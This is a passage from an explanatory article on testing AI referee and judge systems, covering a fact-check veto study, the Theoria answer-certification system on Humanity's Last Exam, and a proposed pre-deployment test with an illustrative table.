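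Conflicting claims made up more than half of Xu's sample, and the veto would perform worse on a more typical mix. AVeriTeC's development set has 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. At the same rates, the veto would correct about 3 verdicts there and block about 55 correct ones. If every vetoed case went to an expert, preventing one error would take roughly 18 reviews, which is worthwhile only if errors are very serious.

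All these figures depend on the "conflicting" labels, which are less certain than the others. Two people re-examined 20 of the claims using the same written guidelines. One found three that should stay unresolved and the other found two, but they had none in common. Xu did not complete a larger human review and presents the rates only as agreement with the dataset's labels.

### Nine answers that disagreed with the key

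Even experts' answer keys can be disputed. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. It rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, and each step must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model judges check whether the stated reason accounts for every change in the step, so an unstated assumption should show up as a change without a reason.

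On 185 problems from a checked subset of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Theoria certified 105 answers, 96 of which matched the key. It declined to certify the other 80, although the solving model had answered 58 of those correctly. For comparison, Saldivar and Slivinski told a single Claude Opus judge to abstain whenever it was uncertain, and it still certified 148 answers, 134 of which were right.

Permission to abstain had a limited effect, but declining more often isn't necessarily better. The Opus judge certified 52 answers that Theoria had declined, and 10 of them were wrong. Sending all 52 to an expert would be worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than about five reviews.

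Nine of Theoria's certified answers disagreed with the answer key. Saldivar and Slivinski asked four AI judges, two based on GPT and two on Claude, to choose between Theoria's answer and the key's or to call the case ambiguous. The judges voted once without knowing which answer was which and once with the sources named. An answer won a case if at least three judges chose it in both votes. Theoria's answer won two cases, the key's won one, and the other six remained ambiguous.

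Naming the sources changed the outcome in two of nine cases. In one, three judges preferred Theoria's answer in the blind vote, but only one did when they could see the labels. Saldivar and Slivinski call this effect minimal, but it is a good reason to hide the sources from a referee.

They also report a more favourable score, which counts a certified answer as correct if it is defensible. By this measure, all 105 were correct. The panel's votes don't support that, since the judges clearly favoured the key in one case and an ambiguous result doesn't show that an answer is right. A forced choice would have produced nine winners and hidden that the judges had no stable majority in six of the cases.

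### A test to run before deployment

A designer can find out whether a referee is useful by testing it on disputes with known answers. These should come from the same panel and field in which the referee will be used. Experts should label the disputes without seeing the referee's verdicts, and should be able to mark a dispute as impossible to settle from the available material. The designer should not test the referee on disputes used to set its abstention thresholds.

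The designer should report majority-correct and minority-correct cases separately. The following invented results come from 200 disputes with 2 against 1 splits:

| Input | Cases | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts shown | 140 majority-correct | 126 | 4 | 10 |
| Counts shown | 60 minority-correct | 12 | 33 | 15 |
| Counts hidden | 140 majority-correct | 122 | 7 | 11 |
| Counts hidden | 60 minority-correct | 21 | 22 | 17 |

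With the counts shown, the referee decides 175 cases and gets 138 right (79%), while the majority gets 130 of the same cases right (74%). The referee gains 8 correct answers because it corrects 12 wrong majorities and overturns 4 right ones. Comparing its 79% with the majority's 70% on all 200 cases would overstate the referee's advantage, because the referee was allowed to skip some hard cases.

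With the counts hidden, the referee corrects 21 and overturns 7, a net gain of 14. It should therefore work without the counts. The designer should also repeat the first run unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance.

The number of disputes in which the minority is right limits how much the test can show. A referee that judges 12 of 60 such disputes correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy on them of anywhere from 12 to 32%. If the majority were right 90% of the time, the designer would need about 600 disputes to find 60 in which the minority was right.

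The designer should separately count disputes in which every panel member is wrong, or which the experts marked as impossible to settle. If the referee can only choose one of the panel's answers or abstain, abstaining is the only correct verdict on these disputes. The designer should also have experts check a random sample of the claims on which the panel agreed, since these never reach the referee. If the panel, the referee or the type of question changes, the old results become unreliable and the designer has to repeat the test with newly labelled disputes.
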